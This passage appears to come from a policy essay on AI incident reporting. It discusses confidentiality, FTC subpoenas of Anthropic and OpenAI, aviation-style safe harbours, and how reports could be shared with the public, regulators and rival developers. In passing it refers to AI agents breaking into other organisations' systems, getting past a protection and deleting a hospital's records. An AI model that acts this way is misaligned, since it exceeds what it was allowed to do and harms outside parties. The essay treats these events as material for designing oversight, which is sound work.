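OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control sensitive information. An employee who sends an evaluator the wrong file, even with good intentions, could expose a customer's data or a security weakness. Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether that happened here.

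Even if OpenAI was right, colleagues who don't know exactly which rule the three broke may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing the rule and giving examples of what staff may tell an evaluator without permission. Before reporting, aviation workers can check a written list of conditions to see what protection they will get.

There is no evidence yet that reporting inside OpenAI fell. Checking would require the number of cases employees flagged before and after October, and even those counts would be hard to interpret because the company's flagging framework was less than a month old at the time. OpenAI also agreed in November to let outside assessors work inside the company, which doesn't suggest a general retreat from scrutiny.

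### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency was looking for possible violations and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

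An investigation like this can make employees more careful about what they write. If an engineer records that a model "recklessly" attacked a company, the FTC's lawyers could quote the word in a case about misleading safety claims. Managers may then prefer phone calls to written reviews, which would leave fewer records for a later investigator. Anthropic has warned that the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. SB 53's confidentiality rules stop the public from requesting reports from the state, but they do not stop a federal agency from demanding documents from the company.

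The argument for the FTC is that someone must be able to compare a company's public statements with its private ones. If confidentiality blocked every subpoena, a company could publicly call an incident minor while its own staff described it as serious.

The probe began in the summer. Both companies published more incidents in September, and Anthropic did so again in October, so the timing gives little reason to think the probe has silenced companies. But it is unclear when each company received its subpoena, and candid internal notes could have become rarer without anyone outside noticing.

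The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers a reasonable compromise. The FAA cannot use a confidential report against the person who filed it, but it can use radar records, witnesses and anything else it finds for itself. An AI law could similarly stop regulators from using an employee's near-miss report to impose a penalty, while still letting them investigate the agent's logs and the company's public claims.

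### Would a safe harbour work for AI?

A safe harbour promises lower penalties to those who report early and candidly. The president's AI task force recommended regulatory flexibility, which would be a safe harbour if it covers AI developers.

If the ASRS conditions for immunity had applied to the 2026 cases, OpenAI would have missed the ten-day limit for the Medicare portal because it waited a month. Anthropic would have met the limit for the three break-ins it announced on 30 July, because it began its search only after 21 July. But a regulator could treat the models' entry into other people's systems as equivalent to an accident, which would rule out immunity however quickly the company reported.

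A safe harbour would have suited OpenAI's discovery in May much better. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, and the staff had not intended what happened. A protected report could have warned other developers with little damage to OpenAI. A safe harbour is therefore most useful for near misses, while a duty to report works better for events that have harmed somebody.

Requiring a clean record for five years would work badly for AI developers. A pilot may break a rule once or twice in a career, but a company that runs agents all day would soon lose its protection and have no reason to keep reporting. A better condition would withhold protection when an event has a cause that the company has already reported but not fixed.

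A bigger problem is that a state safe harbour would offer a large AI developer much less than immunity offers a pilot. Losing a licence can end a pilot's career, while California's fines are tiny beside the developer's revenue. The company probably worries more about lawsuits, customers and the FTC, none of which the safe harbour would affect. The same promise would be worth more in Europe, where fines can be much larger.

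Lawmakers could extend the safe harbour to lawsuits, but then victims would bear their own losses whenever a company reported an incident. A hospital whose records an AI agent had deleted, for example, would lose its claim because the developer had reported the deletion. It would be fairer to limit the safe harbour to regulators' penalties, and to withdraw it if the company left out important facts that it knew.

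### When removing names does not hide the source

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, so a pilot's account is hard to trace once names are removed. Reports from frontier AI developers would be easier to trace because there are only a few such companies. If six of them shared anonymised reports, each could rule itself out and would have five candidates left. A detail such as the type of test or the contractor that built it might then be enough to identify the company.

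For reports between companies, the IRS is the better model, because its reports identify their source and only certain readers can see them. A company would have to trust its competitors not to leak the report, but it would know exactly who had seen it. Employees need anonymity more, but the details of a report can identify them too. If only eight people had access to a log, quoting it narrows the possible sources to those eight. A neutral recipient could help by checking the facts with the reporter and then asking the company a broader question that doesn't reveal which log prompted it.

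Secrecy can also keep others from challenging a rating that is too low. Suppose a developer reports a break-in to a regulator and calls it minor, and the regulator lacks the staff to check. If both the facts and the grade stay secret, the victim, rival companies and independent researchers cannot object. During the Fukushima accident, the French regulator could publish a higher level than Japan's because the loss of cooling was public knowledge.

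Confidentiality should therefore protect the people who report and the technical details that others could misuse, without hiding that an event happened. The table shows one possible way to divide the information.

| Information | The public | The regulator | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates when the event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the victim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
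| Who noticed the event first | The organisation, without personal names | Yes | The organisation, without personal names |
| The developer's name | Yes, if the event affected an outsider | Yes | Yes |
| The grade, the reasons for it and any later change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the agent got past a protection | Not until the weakness is fixed | Yes | Yes, if they may have the same weakness |
| The victim's name | Only with the victim's consent | Yes | Only with the victim's consent |
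| The name of an employee who reported | No | Only with the employee's consent | No |

The dates when an incident happened, was detected and was reported matter most. They are hard for a competitor to exploit, and they let readers distinguish late detection from late reporting. The reasons for a grade matter nearly as much, because an outsider given only a "low severity" grade has nothing to dispute.

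A regulator can treat near misses inside a company more gently. It could publish only the lesson from each one, without the developer's name, and separately publish how many confidential reports each company filed that year. A high number would not prove that a company was dangerous, for the same reason that ASRS counts don't measure risk. But if a company ran thousands of agent tests and reported no near misses, the regulator would have good reason to ask how it had looked for them.
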